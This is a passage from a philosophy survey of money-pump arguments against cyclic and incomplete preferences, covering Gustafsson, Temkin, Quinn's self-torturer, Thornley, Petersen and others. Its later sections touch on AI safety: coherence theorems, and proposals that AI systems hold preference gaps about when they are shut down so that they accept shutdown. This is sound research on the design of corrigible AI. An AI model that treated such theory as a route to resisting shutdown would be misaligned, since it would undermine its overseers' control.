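The pump doesn't work on the coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups. Suppose she starts with three lumps, and the exploiter offers her the chance to pay to keep them, then to switch to one lump, then to switch to two. She is indifferent at the last offer, so she may end up with either two lumps or three. Both are at least as good to her as one lump, so she refuses the second offer and has no reason to accept the first.

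Gustafsson extends the argument to her by adding small costs that turn her preferences into a strict cycle. Suppose the cup with one lump is free, the cup with two costs one cent, and the cup with three costs two cents. If a cent breaks a tie, she prefers one lump to two, and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three and will pay two cents for it, so she prefers three lumps to one. The same method works for a person who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C.

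The argument assumes that a small cost breaks a tie, which is a case of transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves like a gap, and that a separate money pump works against gaps. If that pump fails, his answer fails too.

He also has an argument that adds no costs. It uses three gambles on a wheel that can stop on red, blue or green.

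| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Q | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| R | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

P gives her a better cup than Q on red, and she likes their cups equally on the other two colours. Q beats R in the same way on green, and R beats P on blue. If she prefers a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse, she strictly prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and this cycle lets the pump work again.

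But if the three colours are equally likely, each gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about which cup she gets, she has good reason to be indifferent among the gambles. Someone who accepts that ties can be intransitive can therefore question the dominance principle instead of her own preferences.

Another difficulty, raised by Mongin (2012) in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, is that the event a gamble depends on may change how a person ranks the outcomes. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three mountains for next year. If he is very fit he will find them equally dull, and if he is unfit equally horrible, so he has a preference only if he is moderately fit. Gambles that depend on his fitness then produce no cycle. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but does not apply to everyone. The objection is weaker in the coffee example, because where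 a wheel stops rarely affects a person's taste for sugar.

### Defences of cyclic preference

Some philosophers think cyclic preferences can be reasonable. Larry Temkin argues that even "better than" may not be transitive, and one of his main examples concerns pain in a very long life. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, and at each further step a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer seems worse. After enough steps, the pain is only an extra mosquito bite every month. If "better than" is transitive, the bites are worse than the torture, which almost nobody believes.

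Gustafsson mentions a similar cycle from population ethics. Population A is large, and everyone in it has an excellent life. Population B is far larger, but everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Population C has the same members as B but less total well-being. The people from A, a minority in C, have excellent lives, and the rest have lives worth living but worse than those in B. Many people prefer A to B and B to C, but they also prefer C to A because C only adds lives worth living.

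A defender of transitivity has to reject at least one step in each example. In the pain example, this means that at some point a slightly milder pain stops being worse, however long it lasts. It is hard to say where, but it is also hard to say how many grains of sand make a heap, and nobody concludes that a heap can therefore be smaller than a single grain. Temkin's conclusion is harder to accept, because if every option is worse than some other, a person who wants to choose well has no option to choose.

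In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) describes a person who wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Every week he may compare all the settings and then move up by one for $10,000, but he can never permanently move down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. If he follows these preferences one step at a time, he ends up at 1,000 with $10 million, though he would rather be at 0 with nothing.

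Quinn thinks the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable and that the mistake is to follow them one step at a time. On his view, the self-torturer should decide in advance on a sensible setting and stop there, even though he will then prefer to go one setting further. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses a related approach based on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, allows that moving up may always best satisfy the self-torturer's preferences but denies that the self-torturer always ought to do so.

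Others doubt that the preferences are reasonable. Gustafsson points out that a person can tell neighbouring cups of coffee apart indirectly. A cup with one lump of sugar tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two tastes the same as a cup with three. Similarly, the self-torturer could find two neighbouring settings of which only one feels different from some third setting. Since he may compare all the settings every week, he can discover that a step makes him worse off even if he can't feel the difference directly.

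Looking ahead would also save him from agony. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings unless it is at least 150 steps above the other, and that once he declines to move up, he must stay where he is. From 851 or above, he would go on to 1,000. At 850 he would stop, because going on would take him 150 steps higher. By the same reasoning, he would stop if he were at 700, 550, 400, 250 or 100. So, starting at 0, he would move up to 100, collect $1 million and stop. But if the device had 1,050 settings above 0, he would never start. Where he stops therefore depends on how many settings the device has, which is a poor basis for choosing how much pain to accept.

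Andreou (2020), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that writers on the case have not clearly identified what makes it puzzling. The puzzle seems to be that a series of rational choices foreseeably leads him to an option he likes less than his starting point. In other work, Andreou points out that people also judge options as great, good or terrible without comparing them in pairs, and that rational choice includes not ending up in a needlessly low category. The self-torturer may therefore stop at any setting that leaves him fairly rich and fairly comfortable, even though he prefers the next setting.

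This advice is more useful than telling someone to follow each preference, and it works because the categories form a ranking without cycles. It is harder to apply near the edges of a category, since no single step clearly takes him from a good life to a bad one. It doesn't narrow the choice for the person who counts goods, because she would probably put X, Y and Z in the same category and could take any of them.

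## The money-pump argument against gaps

A person with cyclic preferences can be exploited because, whichever option she has, she strictly prefers another. Someone whose ranking merely has gaps is never in that position, but she can still end up with less than she started with, because maximality allows her to exchange an option for another that she cannot rank against it.

### A pump she can stop

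Suppose the person with the four job offers has accepted A, and a recruiter offers to exchange it for B, and then to exchange B for A-minus. Her preferences have a gap between the jobs in each pair, so she may agree both times. If she does, she ends up with a worse job than A, which she could have kept by doing nothing.

Gustafsson, who traces the example to Chang, calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. E-admissibility does not protect her from it, because each choice is between two jobs that are each best at some admissible weight. The first exchange makes sense at weights up to 0.5 and the second at weights above about 0.53. No single weight supports both, but the rule applies to each choice separately.

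This is a poor scheme for exploiting someone, because she may stop at B. The recruiter has then only swapped one job for another, which may be no gain to the recruiter and no loss to her. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if going along is never irrational but she could rationally decline at some step. This pump is non-forcing, since she could rationally decline at either step.

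She can also avoid ending up with A-minus by refusing the first exchange. Gustafsson argues that she must refuse, since the exchange could leave her with something worse than A but not with anything better.

Another pump, from the economist Peter Hammond, removes this protection. It uses B-minus, a slightly worse version of B that scores 2 on achievement and 11 on time. The recruiter asks her to pick one of two rooms, the first offering a choice between A-minus and B, and the second a choice between A and B-minus. Whichever room she picks, she may end up with a slightly worse version of a job she could have had in the other. But she may instead get B from the first room or A from the second, so this pump is non-forcing too.

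### The forcing version

Gustafsson's own pump, the Precaution Money Pump, exploits the agent's caution. It needs one more job, A-minus-minus, with 10 on achievement and 2 on time. A-minus-minus is clearly worse than A-minus, but it beats B at weights above about 0.56. B-minus is clearly worse than B, but it beats A at weights below about 0.47. So there is a gap between A-minus-minus and B, and another between B-minus and A.

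She starts with A. The recruiter makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one, and she knows in advance what they will be.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What she may end up with if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | A-minus-minus or B |
| 2 | A-minus-minus | B |
| 3 | B | A or B-minus |
| 4 | B-minus | A |

The last column follows from reasoning backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, she chooses between B-minus and keeping A. Neither beats the other, so she might do either.
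2. At the third offer, she can have B. If she refuses, she may end up with B-minus, which is worse than B, or with A, which is no better than B. She has something to lose by refusing and nothing to gain, so she takes B.
3. At the second offer, she can have A-minus-minus. If she refuses, she will take B at the next offer. Neither of these beats the other, so she might do either.
4. At the first offer, she can have A-minus. If she refuses, she may end up with A-minus-minus, which is worse, or with B, which is no better. So she takes A-minus.

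She has given up a point of achievement, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers. She never compares A-minus with A, because she expects to give up A at the third offer if she gets that far.

As with cycles, the recruiter can make the loss much larger by repeating the pump many times, provided that small differences in money do not remove her gaps.

The reasoning above assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally at offers she might reach only by mistake. As in the pump against cycles, Gustafsson removes this assumption in stages. Suppose first that she could refuse offers 1, 2 and 3 without irrationality. Then she still trusts herself at the fourth offer, where she might take either job, so refusing the third is irrational. Suppose next that she could refuse offers 1 and 2 without irrationality. Then she would take B at the third offer and might accept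 or refuse the second, so refusing the first is irrational. Suppose finally that she could refuse offer 1 without irrationality. One of the first two refusals is irrational, as just shown, so it must be the second, and she would take A-minus-minus there. But she prefers A-minus to A-minus-minus, so she should not have refused offer 1. She must therefore accept the first offer.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, avoid the same assumption in an argument about people who treat bets with unknown odds differently from bets with known odds. Gustafsson has also published *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025) in *Theory and Decision*.

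On Gustafsson's account, a person prefers one option to another if she is disposed to rank it higher when she compares them. Completeness therefore requires a rational person only to be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them, not to have an opinion about every pair beforehand. A calculator can likewise work out any sum without storing the answers. The job seeker still fails to meet the requirement, since she has compared A with B and has not arrived at a ranking.

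### What the argument assumes

The pump against gaps needs most of the premises that support the pump against cycles, and two more of its own.

| Premise | Pump against cycles | Pump against gaps |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrational to pay for something one could knowingly have kept for free | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences are irrational if they would force irrational choices in even one possible situation, and the pump is such a situation | Yes | Yes |
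| A rational person reasons backwards from later choices | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes |
| A strict preference survives some small cost | Yes | No |
| A gap survives a small loss on either side | No | Yes |
| Precaution | No | Yes |

In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's money pump against cyclic preferences, the victim has a strict preference at every step, and the only question is whether she should act on it. In the pump against gaps, she has no preference at two of the four offers, so Gustafsson needs the precaution principle to get from "she might do either" to "she must accept".

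### Gaps that survive small losses

Relabelling the ties in a complete ranking as gaps would not make anyone easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore counts a pair as a gap only if making at least one of the options slightly worse leaves the pair unranked, and otherwise treats it as a tie.

He then assumes that the resistance is symmetrical, so that if the pair stays unranked when one option gets slightly worse, it also stays unranked when the other does. He argues that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and that it would be odd if this perplexity could remain after a slight loss to one option but not to the other.

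The premise holds for A and B, because the gap between them remains even if either loses several points, and the money pump involves losses of only one or two.

It can fail at the edge of a range. Suppose A's achievement score puts it exactly level with B at a weight of 0.7 and behind B at every lower weight. By the job seeker's rule this is a gap, because B is not ahead at every weight. Any further loss to A makes her prefer B, but the gap remains if B loses a point on time. Someone whose gaps were all of this kind would escape the pump, but few people would have only such gaps.

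Gustafsson also considers an unusual exception to completeness. A person may be unable to compare existing with never having existed. Her life could go slightly worse, but it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. He replies that completeness need only cover outcomes that could result from some decision she might face, and nobody can choose never to have existed.

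### Precaution

The precaution principle concerns a person who can keep an option X or move on to a second choice, between a souring of X and some option Y. If she prefers X to its souring, and does not prefer Y to the souring, the principle requires her to keep X. Gustafsson derives it as follows:

1. If she moves on and then takes the souring, the two choices together are irrational, because she could have had X.
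2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational, because separability lets her consider only what is still available, and she does not prefer Y to the souring.
4. So if she takes the souring, the irrational choice was the first one.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person in fact does later. So the first choice is irrational even if she goes on to take Y.

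He supports the fourth step by appealing to regret. Someone who has gone from A to B to A-minus will regret giving up A, but she will not regret exchanging B for A-minus, because she didn't prefer job B.

The fifth step replaces his 2016 view that taking B is rational if she then keeps it and irrational if she goes on to A-minus. Many people would judge her this way afterwards, but the view cannot help her decide, since she would need to know what she will do later to know whether taking B is rational.

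Gustafsson allows that the rationality of a choice may depend on what the chooser *expects* to do later, and this seems to be the weakest point in the derivation. Suppose she knows from experience that when she can't rank two options, she sticks with the one she has. If the recruiter offers her B-minus at the fourth step of the pump, she will keep A. Given that, the third offer is a choice between B and A, and her habit is to keep A. The first two offers are then choices between a worse version of A and A, so she refuses all four offers and loses nothing.

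Under the precaution principle, she should not rely on this prediction. Gustafsson notes that his derivation assumes nothing about her beliefs, so he takes it to hold equally well even if she is certain what she will do. Anyone who replies that breaking her habit would be irrational has to give up separability, because her preferences at the fourth offer give her no reason to keep A.

But she can make the weaker claim that she will in fact follow her habit. If she has good evidence of this and then takes a soured job on a whim, she has wrongly predicted her own behavior. It is hard to find an irrational choice anywhere in the series, so we should doubt either that the series is irrational (step 1) or that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice (step 2).

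Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to step 2. His agent is torn between two complete rankings. One ranks the options B, A, A-minus from best to worst, and the other ranks them A, A-minus, B. The first supports exchanging A for B, and the second supports exchanging B for A-minus. Neither exchange is irrational on its own, but making both is, because both rankings put A above A-minus. In a later version, the agent starts out mistakenly confident that she will keep B.

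Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of the series would then be idle, because it never steers her away from finishing the series. This complaint is reasonable, but it also suggests a different answer, that the series is unfortunate but not irrational. Rabinowicz leans this way in an earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He argues that rationality in action is a local requirement, applying to single choices and not to whole series, and he questions whether being open to exploitation proves that a person is irrational.

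The precaution principle also has odd implications for people who are not facing a money pump. Raz's lawyer, for example, can't rank her career against life as a clarinettist. If leaving the firm is final, maximality allows her to leave. Now suppose the firm promises to take her back at a slightly lower salary if she asks within a year, and she doesn't expect to learn anything new in that time. If she leaves, she will have a choice between music and the lower-paid law career, and she doesn't prefer music to that career. The principle therefore requires her to stay, even though she would be free to ignore the firm's promise.

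A defender of the principle could answer that this only shows gaps fit badly with planning ahead, since someone who ranked the two careers or found them equally good would avoid the problem. But the principle is supposed to be plausible before we decide whether gaps are rational. Anyone who finds the advice to the lawyer absurd has a reason to reject the principle and keep the gap.

### Separability

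Without separability, the job seeker can stop the pump at the second choice. In the simple pump, when the recruiter offers her A-minus for B, she could reason that giving up A was sensible only if she does not then take A-minus, and that she should therefore keep B.

Gustafsson thinks this reasoning gives weight to something that no longer matters. By the second choice, the person can no longer get A, whatever she does. Her earlier chance to have it is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a theatre ticket, which is no reason to sit through a play she no longer wants to see. In an online reply to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Gustafsson adds that nothing still available at the second choice is better than A-minus, so the person has no reason at that point to rule it out.

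The comparison with the ticket is imperfect. The theatregoer has lost the money whether she goes or stays, so the loss cannot favour either choice, but the job seeker has not yet lost anything. If she keeps B, she will have exchanged A for a job she cannot rank against it. If she takes A-minus, she will have made herself worse off than she needed to be. Gustafsson could still reply that "worse off than she needed to be" is a comparison with a job she can no longer have.

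*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online essay, objects that arguments like Gustafsson's treat people as if they could not remember their earlier choices. This slightly overstates the premise. Under Separability, the agent can remember A, but the memory gives her no reason to prefer B to A-minus. The disagreement is over whether the memory does give her such a reason, and several philosophers have based rules of choice on the view that it does.

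Separability also supports the pump against cycles, so a person who gives it up weakens both arguments. The weakening could go further, since *On money pumps* defines invulnerability to money pumps formally and proves that a person's behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the usual consistency conditions. A defender of gaps can avoid this by rejecting precaution instead, because the pump against cycles does not use it.

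### Whether a theorem settles the matter

In discussions of AI safety, people often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or risk pursuing a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. If there were such a theorem, an agent with gaps would necessarily be exploitable, since no agent with an incomplete ranking maximises expected utility.

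Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem of this kind exists, and goes through the results that people usually cite. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe a person as maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, so the theorem assumes it and gives no reason to accept it. Savage's theorem, and another by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, have the same form. Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss, but the loss comes from bets that a person accepts because her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and the arguments place no limits on her preferences.

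The Complete Class Theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations, is the nearest thing to a coherence theorem. It shows, roughly, that a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if and only if no other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it is not an argument against gaps either.

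Thornley can accept that these theorems are correct and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. For many purposes, such as predicting what a shopper will pay, assuming that she has no gaps is harmless. But a theorem that assumes completeness cannot establish it. That takes an argument like Gustafsson's pump, whose premises a person may reject. Thornley rejects separability. He proposes that someone with gaps should never take an option worse than one she has already turned down, and argues that this would protect her from every pump of this kind.

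Gustafsson and Thornley largely agree on the logic. Gustafsson says that his case combines a pump that relies on separability with a defence of separability, and that the defence rules out Thornley's proposal. He also points out that the proposal is not new and that he criticises it in his book. The two differ over the argument's purpose. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while many of the writers Thornley criticises want to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. An AI system could avoid every loss by following a policy that Gustafsson considers irrational.

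*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Thornley and reports that many decision theorists already reject completeness as a requirement. They ask only that a person's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that she could fill in the gaps to get a complete and coherent ranking without reversing any preference she already has. The job seeker meets this standard because adopting any single weight between 0.3 and 0.7 would give her a complete ranking that still put A above A-minus. Her gaps do not commit her to anything incoherent, and they leave her worse off only if she faces a particular series of offers and follows the precaution principle.

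### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory starts with completeness, and his argument for it assumes none of the other three axioms. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness. His argument for independence, roughly the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which one a person prefers, assumes both completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the money-pump argument against gaps fails, the later arguments lose a premise.

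Gustafsson's argument for transitivity depends on the claim that gaps are irrational. A person who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums but cannot rank apples against plums has intransitive preferences. Gustafsson rejects these preferences because they contain a gap, so someone who thinks that gaps are rational needs another argument for transitivity.

The obvious pump is non-forcing. Suppose the exploiter lets her choose between apples and plums. If she takes plums, the exploiter trades her pears for the plums and a penny, then apples for the pears and another penny. She ends up with the apples she could have had at the start, two pennies poorer. But she can foresee both trades. If she takes plums, she may end up in that position, or she may keep the plums, which are no better than apples, so she can take the apples at the start.

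Gustafsson has a forcing pump for someone who has the same two preferences but is indifferent between apples and plums. She starts with apples, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one. The first is to keep the apples for a small payment, the second is pears, the third is slightly better plums, and the last is ordinary plums. At the last offer she might keep the apples or take the plums, so at the third she would take the better plums to avoid ending up with the ordinary ones. At the second she would take the pears, which she prefers to the better plums. So at the first she pays to keep the apples she already has, because she prefers them to pears even at a small price.

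The same four offers would also work on the person with the gap, without assuming completeness. But in both cases the third step relies on the precaution principle. She takes the better plums only because she might otherwise choose the ordinary ones, and if she knows she would keep her apples at the end, she can refuse every offer. A person who rejects the precaution principle therefore escapes both the argument for completeness and this argument for transitivity.

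The money pump against cycles is unaffected, since it relies on neither completeness nor precaution. Gustafsson extends it to defend Suzumura consistency, which he calls strong acyclicity. The extension doesn't assume completeness, but it needs either the premise that a small cost breaks a tie or the dominance principle for gambles. So someone who accepts Gustafsson's case against cycles but rejects his case against gaps arrives at Suzumura consistency. Richard Bradley recommends this condition for incomplete preferences, and the job seeker satisfies it.

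## Rules that take account of earlier choices

In the simple pump, the job seeker can protect herself by refusing to give up job A. The philosopher Brian Hedden devised a puzzle in 2015 in which no first choice gives this protection. A traveller cannot rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday she must put $50 in one of two boxes, one holding the safari tickets and the other the scuba tickets. On Tuesday she takes one box. She knows all this in advance, and $50 is too little to settle which holiday she prefers.

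Suppose she puts the $50 with the safari on Monday and takes the scuba box on Tuesday. She gets the scuba holiday alone, though she could have had it with the $50. Yet neither choice goes against her preferences. On Monday she has no reason to favour either box, and on Tuesday she has no preference between the safari with $50 and scuba without it.

Seamus Bradley traces the puzzle to three claims that cannot all be true:

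1. Preferences can be incomplete.
2. A person may choose any maximal option.
3. On Tuesday the traveller may not take the box without the money.

Given her gap, the first two claims imply that she may take that box. Martin Peterson and Adam Elga reject the first claim, Bradley rejects the second, and Hedden rejects the third. If she chose at once among the two holidays with the money and the two without it, maximality would allow only the two with the money. Several rules aim to give the same result when she chooses in two steps.

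### Keeping to a plan

The traveller could make a plan on Monday and carry it out on Tuesday, an approach the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Putting the money with the safari and then taking scuba is a bad plan, because putting the money with scuba and taking scuba is better. She therefore picks one of the two plans that get her the money and sticks to it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil a plan seems to "defy the very notion of preference". This is a strong objection to resolute choice as a remedy for cyclic preferences. To keep Y for free, the person who counts goods would have to refuse Z at the last offer, although she prefers it to Y. The traveller never has to choose against her preferences. On Tuesday she doesn't prefer scuba, so her plan only settles a choice that her preferences leave open.

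Peterson raises a different problem. If she did not know on Monday that she would choose a box on Tuesday, she had no plan to keep, but leaving the money behind seems just as wasteful. Bradley gives this objection little weight, because it is unclear that a person must be consistent about choices she couldn't foresee.

### Refusing what is worse than an option passed up

Thornley proposes never taking an option worse than one already turned down. This rule does not require a plan. When the traveller put the money with the safari, she passed up scuba with $50. Scuba without the money is worse, so she refuses it.

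This rule covers only options already turned down, but a person can also lose by stopping too soon. Suppose the job seeker has A, and a recruiter will offer to swap it for B and then to swap B for A-plus, which is A with an extra point of achievement. The rule lets her keep A, because she has turned down only B, which is no better. But she could have had A-plus. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023), an online essay, Thornley proposes a broader rule. It excludes a series of choices if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good under every ranking she accepts and better under at least one. She may follow any series that remains. He calls the rule Caprice, after one that Brian Weatherson proposed for people with several probability estimates.

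### Adopting one weighting

The person can also solve the puzzle by closing the gap in her ranking. Suppose the job seeker may add one point either to A's achievement or to B's time before choosing between the two jobs. If she improves A, it is worth 2 + 11*w*, and B is worth 12 − 10*w*, so B is better at weights below about 0.48. But at all of those weights she should have improved B instead, so no single weight supports improving A and then taking B.

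The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes that a person should identify with one of her admissible rankings and decide by it. If the job seeker identifies with a weight of 0.6, she improves A and takes it, since it is then worth 8.6 and B only 6. On a view that J. R. G. Williams discusses and seems to favour, she decides first, and her decision changes which weights she accepts. If she improves A, she drops every weight below 0.5, because improving A was not the best choice at those weights. The improved A beats B under every weight that remains.

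These views can respect separability because the change is in her present state of mind. Anyone in the same state of mind on Tuesday would choose the same way, whatever they did on Monday.

Bradley objects that the two views make a choice change a person's attitudes more than it should. On Williams's view, after improving A, the job seeker also prefers A to C, although she was not considering C. Bradley also wants to allow an option that is close to the best on every admissible ranking but best on none. Both views exclude such options, as E-admissibility does, which Levi would count in their favour. It is also unclear how long the adopted weight should last. Identifying with 0.6 for one decision does not make it more accurate than 0.4, so it is hard to see why she should still use it for an unrelated decision next year.

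### Dynamic strong maximality

The economist Sami Petersen gives the most fully worked-out rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023). It adapts Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which removes every beaten option and then anything tied with a removed one, and applies it to plans. A plan specifies what a person will do at each later step, including how she will respond to chance events. Under dynamic strong maximality, she may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

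1. It is strongly maximal among the plans still open to her.
2. At earlier steps, she did not strictly prefer any other acceptable plan to it.

For someone with transitive preferences, the first condition means only that no plan still open is better than the one being considered. On Tuesday, both of the traveller's boxes meet this condition. Scuba without the money fails the second condition, because on Monday she preferred the plan that led to scuba with $50.

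Petersen's results apply to Suzumura consistent preferences, which include all transitive preferences. A person who knows all the offers in advance and reconsiders her plans at each step can reach exactly the outcomes that would be strongly maximal if she chose among all the final outcomes at once. The possible final outcomes in Gustafsson's four-offer pump are A, A-minus, A-minus-minus, B and B-minus, so she ends up with A or B.

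The result also holds if she reasons backwards, as Gustafsson requires. She uses a method that Wlodek Rabinowicz introduced in 1995. Whenever she might later choose either of two options, she works through both possibilities separately and then compares the results. In the four-offer pump, she finds that she can keep A by refusing every offer, without ever acting against a preference. Since A is better than A-minus, she refuses the first offer. Under Gustafsson's precaution principle, she would instead accept A-minus in case she later chooses something worse. The two approaches differ on whether a person may count on making a later choice that is permissible but not required. Under Petersen's method she may, which seems reasonable if she fully intends to make that choice and has no reason to avoid it.

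Petersen extends the result to plans that involve chance, under further conditions. The person must value a plan by the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and prefer one plan to another when it is better under every admissible ranking. Her preferences must also stay the same between steps. If she reconsiders her plans at each step instead of reasoning backwards, the probability of an event must not depend on what she plans to do after it. People with complete preferences need this last condition too. It fails if, for example, someone predicts what she will do and uses the prediction to decide what to offer her.

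The theorem's most restrictive condition in ordinary life is that preferences stay the same. If the traveller reads about lions on Monday night and comes to prefer scuba, the theorem no longer applies to her, and she should take the scuba box.

### Sunk costs and separability

Someone who comes across the same two boxes on Tuesday without having made Monday's choice may take either, but the traveller may take only the one with the money, although she has the same options and preferences. Elga thinks this difference is a defect in a theory of rational choice. Gustafsson makes the same complaint about Thornley's rule and compares following the rule to counting a sunk cost.

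The comparison with the sunk cost fallacy is partly correct. Suppose a woman buys a theatre ticket for $50, and on the night she cannot rank going against staying at home. If she stays at home, she will have paid $50 for an evening she could have had for nothing. Thornley's rule and Petersen's both require her to go because she has already spent the money.

But the usual warning against sunk costs is about someone who would now prefer to stay at home. Taken literally, Thornley's short rule would wrongly have her go to the play, because an evening at home without the $50 is still worse than the evening she passed up. To avoid this, the rule should be used only to choose among options that her present preferences allow. Petersen describes the second condition of dynamic strong maximality this way, as a partial tie-breaker.

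With that restriction, counting past costs may be sensible. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) argues that the sunk-cost effect and people's tendency to stick with what they have can be explained as rational ways of acting on incomplete preferences.

Seamus Bradley defends the traveller's use of the past by separating choosing from picking. The traveller chooses when her preferences favour an option and picks when they don't, as a shopper does when taking one of several identical cans of soup. Bradley accepts separability for choosing but not for picking. By putting the money with the safari, the traveller commits herself to picking the safari later, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its consequences without having thought of them all. So she doesn't need a conscious plan, and the rule also covers choices she did not foresee. The commitment gives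 her little reason to act on any single occasion, but a policy of keeping such commitments benefits her, as a policy of regular exercise does.

Someone who thinks that separability applies to everything a person does will not be satisfied, since Bradley still allows violations, though only where the agent's preferences don't rank the options. But this limit matters, because in those cases the agent loses nothing on Tuesday by taking account of what she chose on Monday.

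Hedden would say that she may take either box. On his view, every requirement of rationality concerns a person at a single time, so what she may do depends on her state of mind now. On Tuesday she prefers neither box to the other, and how she came to be in that state makes no difference. The drawback is that leaving $50 behind does not count as irrational, even though on Monday she preferred not to do so and on Tuesday she remembers why.

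The disagreement has less practical effect than it might seem to, because Hedden's view permits her to take either box. She can always take the one with the money and never act irrationally by his standard, so even someone who accepts his view can adopt one of these rules as a habit. She only has to give up the claim that breaking the habit would be irrational.

### Whether a person should close her gaps

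Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person with gaps in their preferences would do better to adopt a complete ranking. Their exchange with Thornley and Petersen arose from proposals for AI systems that accept being shut down. Thornley had suggested that such systems should have preference gaps between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times.

Their example has two friends choosing a pizza together. David and John assign the toppings these values:

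| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get several chances to swap their pizza for another, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either topping. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni.

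Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. They never swap, so David gets 2 on average and John gets 1.5. If both agree in advance to stop blocking swaps, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so David gets 2.5 on average and John gets 2. They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom.

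If the second situation is twice as common as the first, David would lose too much anchovy under the agreement. They can fix this with a random draw that makes David give up his veto only half the time. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities always exist when a person prefers one option to a second and can't rank a third against either, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. If we think of David and John as two rankings that one person accepts, she has a reason to add preferences until the pattern disappears. She can then treat any remaining gaps as ties, and a single scale of value describes all her choices.

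Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses. David and John must have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. They also think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they swap, which is odd unless someone else designed their preferences. And if mushroom is easy to exchange for sausage, they may want it for that reason, so the values in the table would no longer be a good guide to which swaps to accept.

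Thornley's main objection is that the argument assumes a person keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative, which maximality doesn't require. A person who follows Caprice and knows that she can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni will take at least the first step, so she never ends up with mushroom. If she doesn't look ahead, she doesn't know what she missed, so missing it gives her no reason to change her preferences.

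Wentworth replies that a person who looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. Thornley answers that she can estimate how likely they are, treat each swap as a gamble, and avoid any gamble she likes less than another available one. This seems right, though it does not tell her which gambles to prefer when their outcomes are unranked.

The argument for closing gaps in preferences works better when a designer who can look ahead sets the preferences of someone who can't, but it still depends on the odds. Suppose a short-sighted job seeker chooses between A and B and will then get one of two offers. One replaces B with an improved A, so she loses out if she took A. The other replaces A with an improved B, so she loses out if she took B. If the offers are equally likely, she loses out half the time whatever the designer makes her prefer. If the first has a 60% chance, making her always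 take B reduces her chance of losing out to 40%, but only looking ahead would remove it.

### How far the gaps would close

Under dynamic strong maximality, each option a person turns down rules out others later, so the rule might gradually make her act as if she had a complete ranking, even if she has no reason to adopt one. Petersen argues that this does not happen if she knows from the start what choices she may face. All the outcomes that were permissible at the beginning can still result, and the rule limits only which outcomes she reaches. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked its direction arbitrarily.

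Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning. Once the person picks a plan, she behaves as if she had a complete ranking that fits it. Petersen replies that such a ranking would be a poor guide to what she would do if she faced the same choice again. Suppose the traveller chooses this year between the safari and scuba with $50, and next year between the safari with $50 and scuba. She should not take the safari this year and scuba next, because the opposite order gives her the same two holidays and $100. The other three combinations are permissible, including scuba both times. If we recorded her gap between the safari and scuba with $50 as a tie, transitivity would imply that she prefers the safari to scuba when neither comes with money, and we would wrongly predict that she would never take scuba both times.

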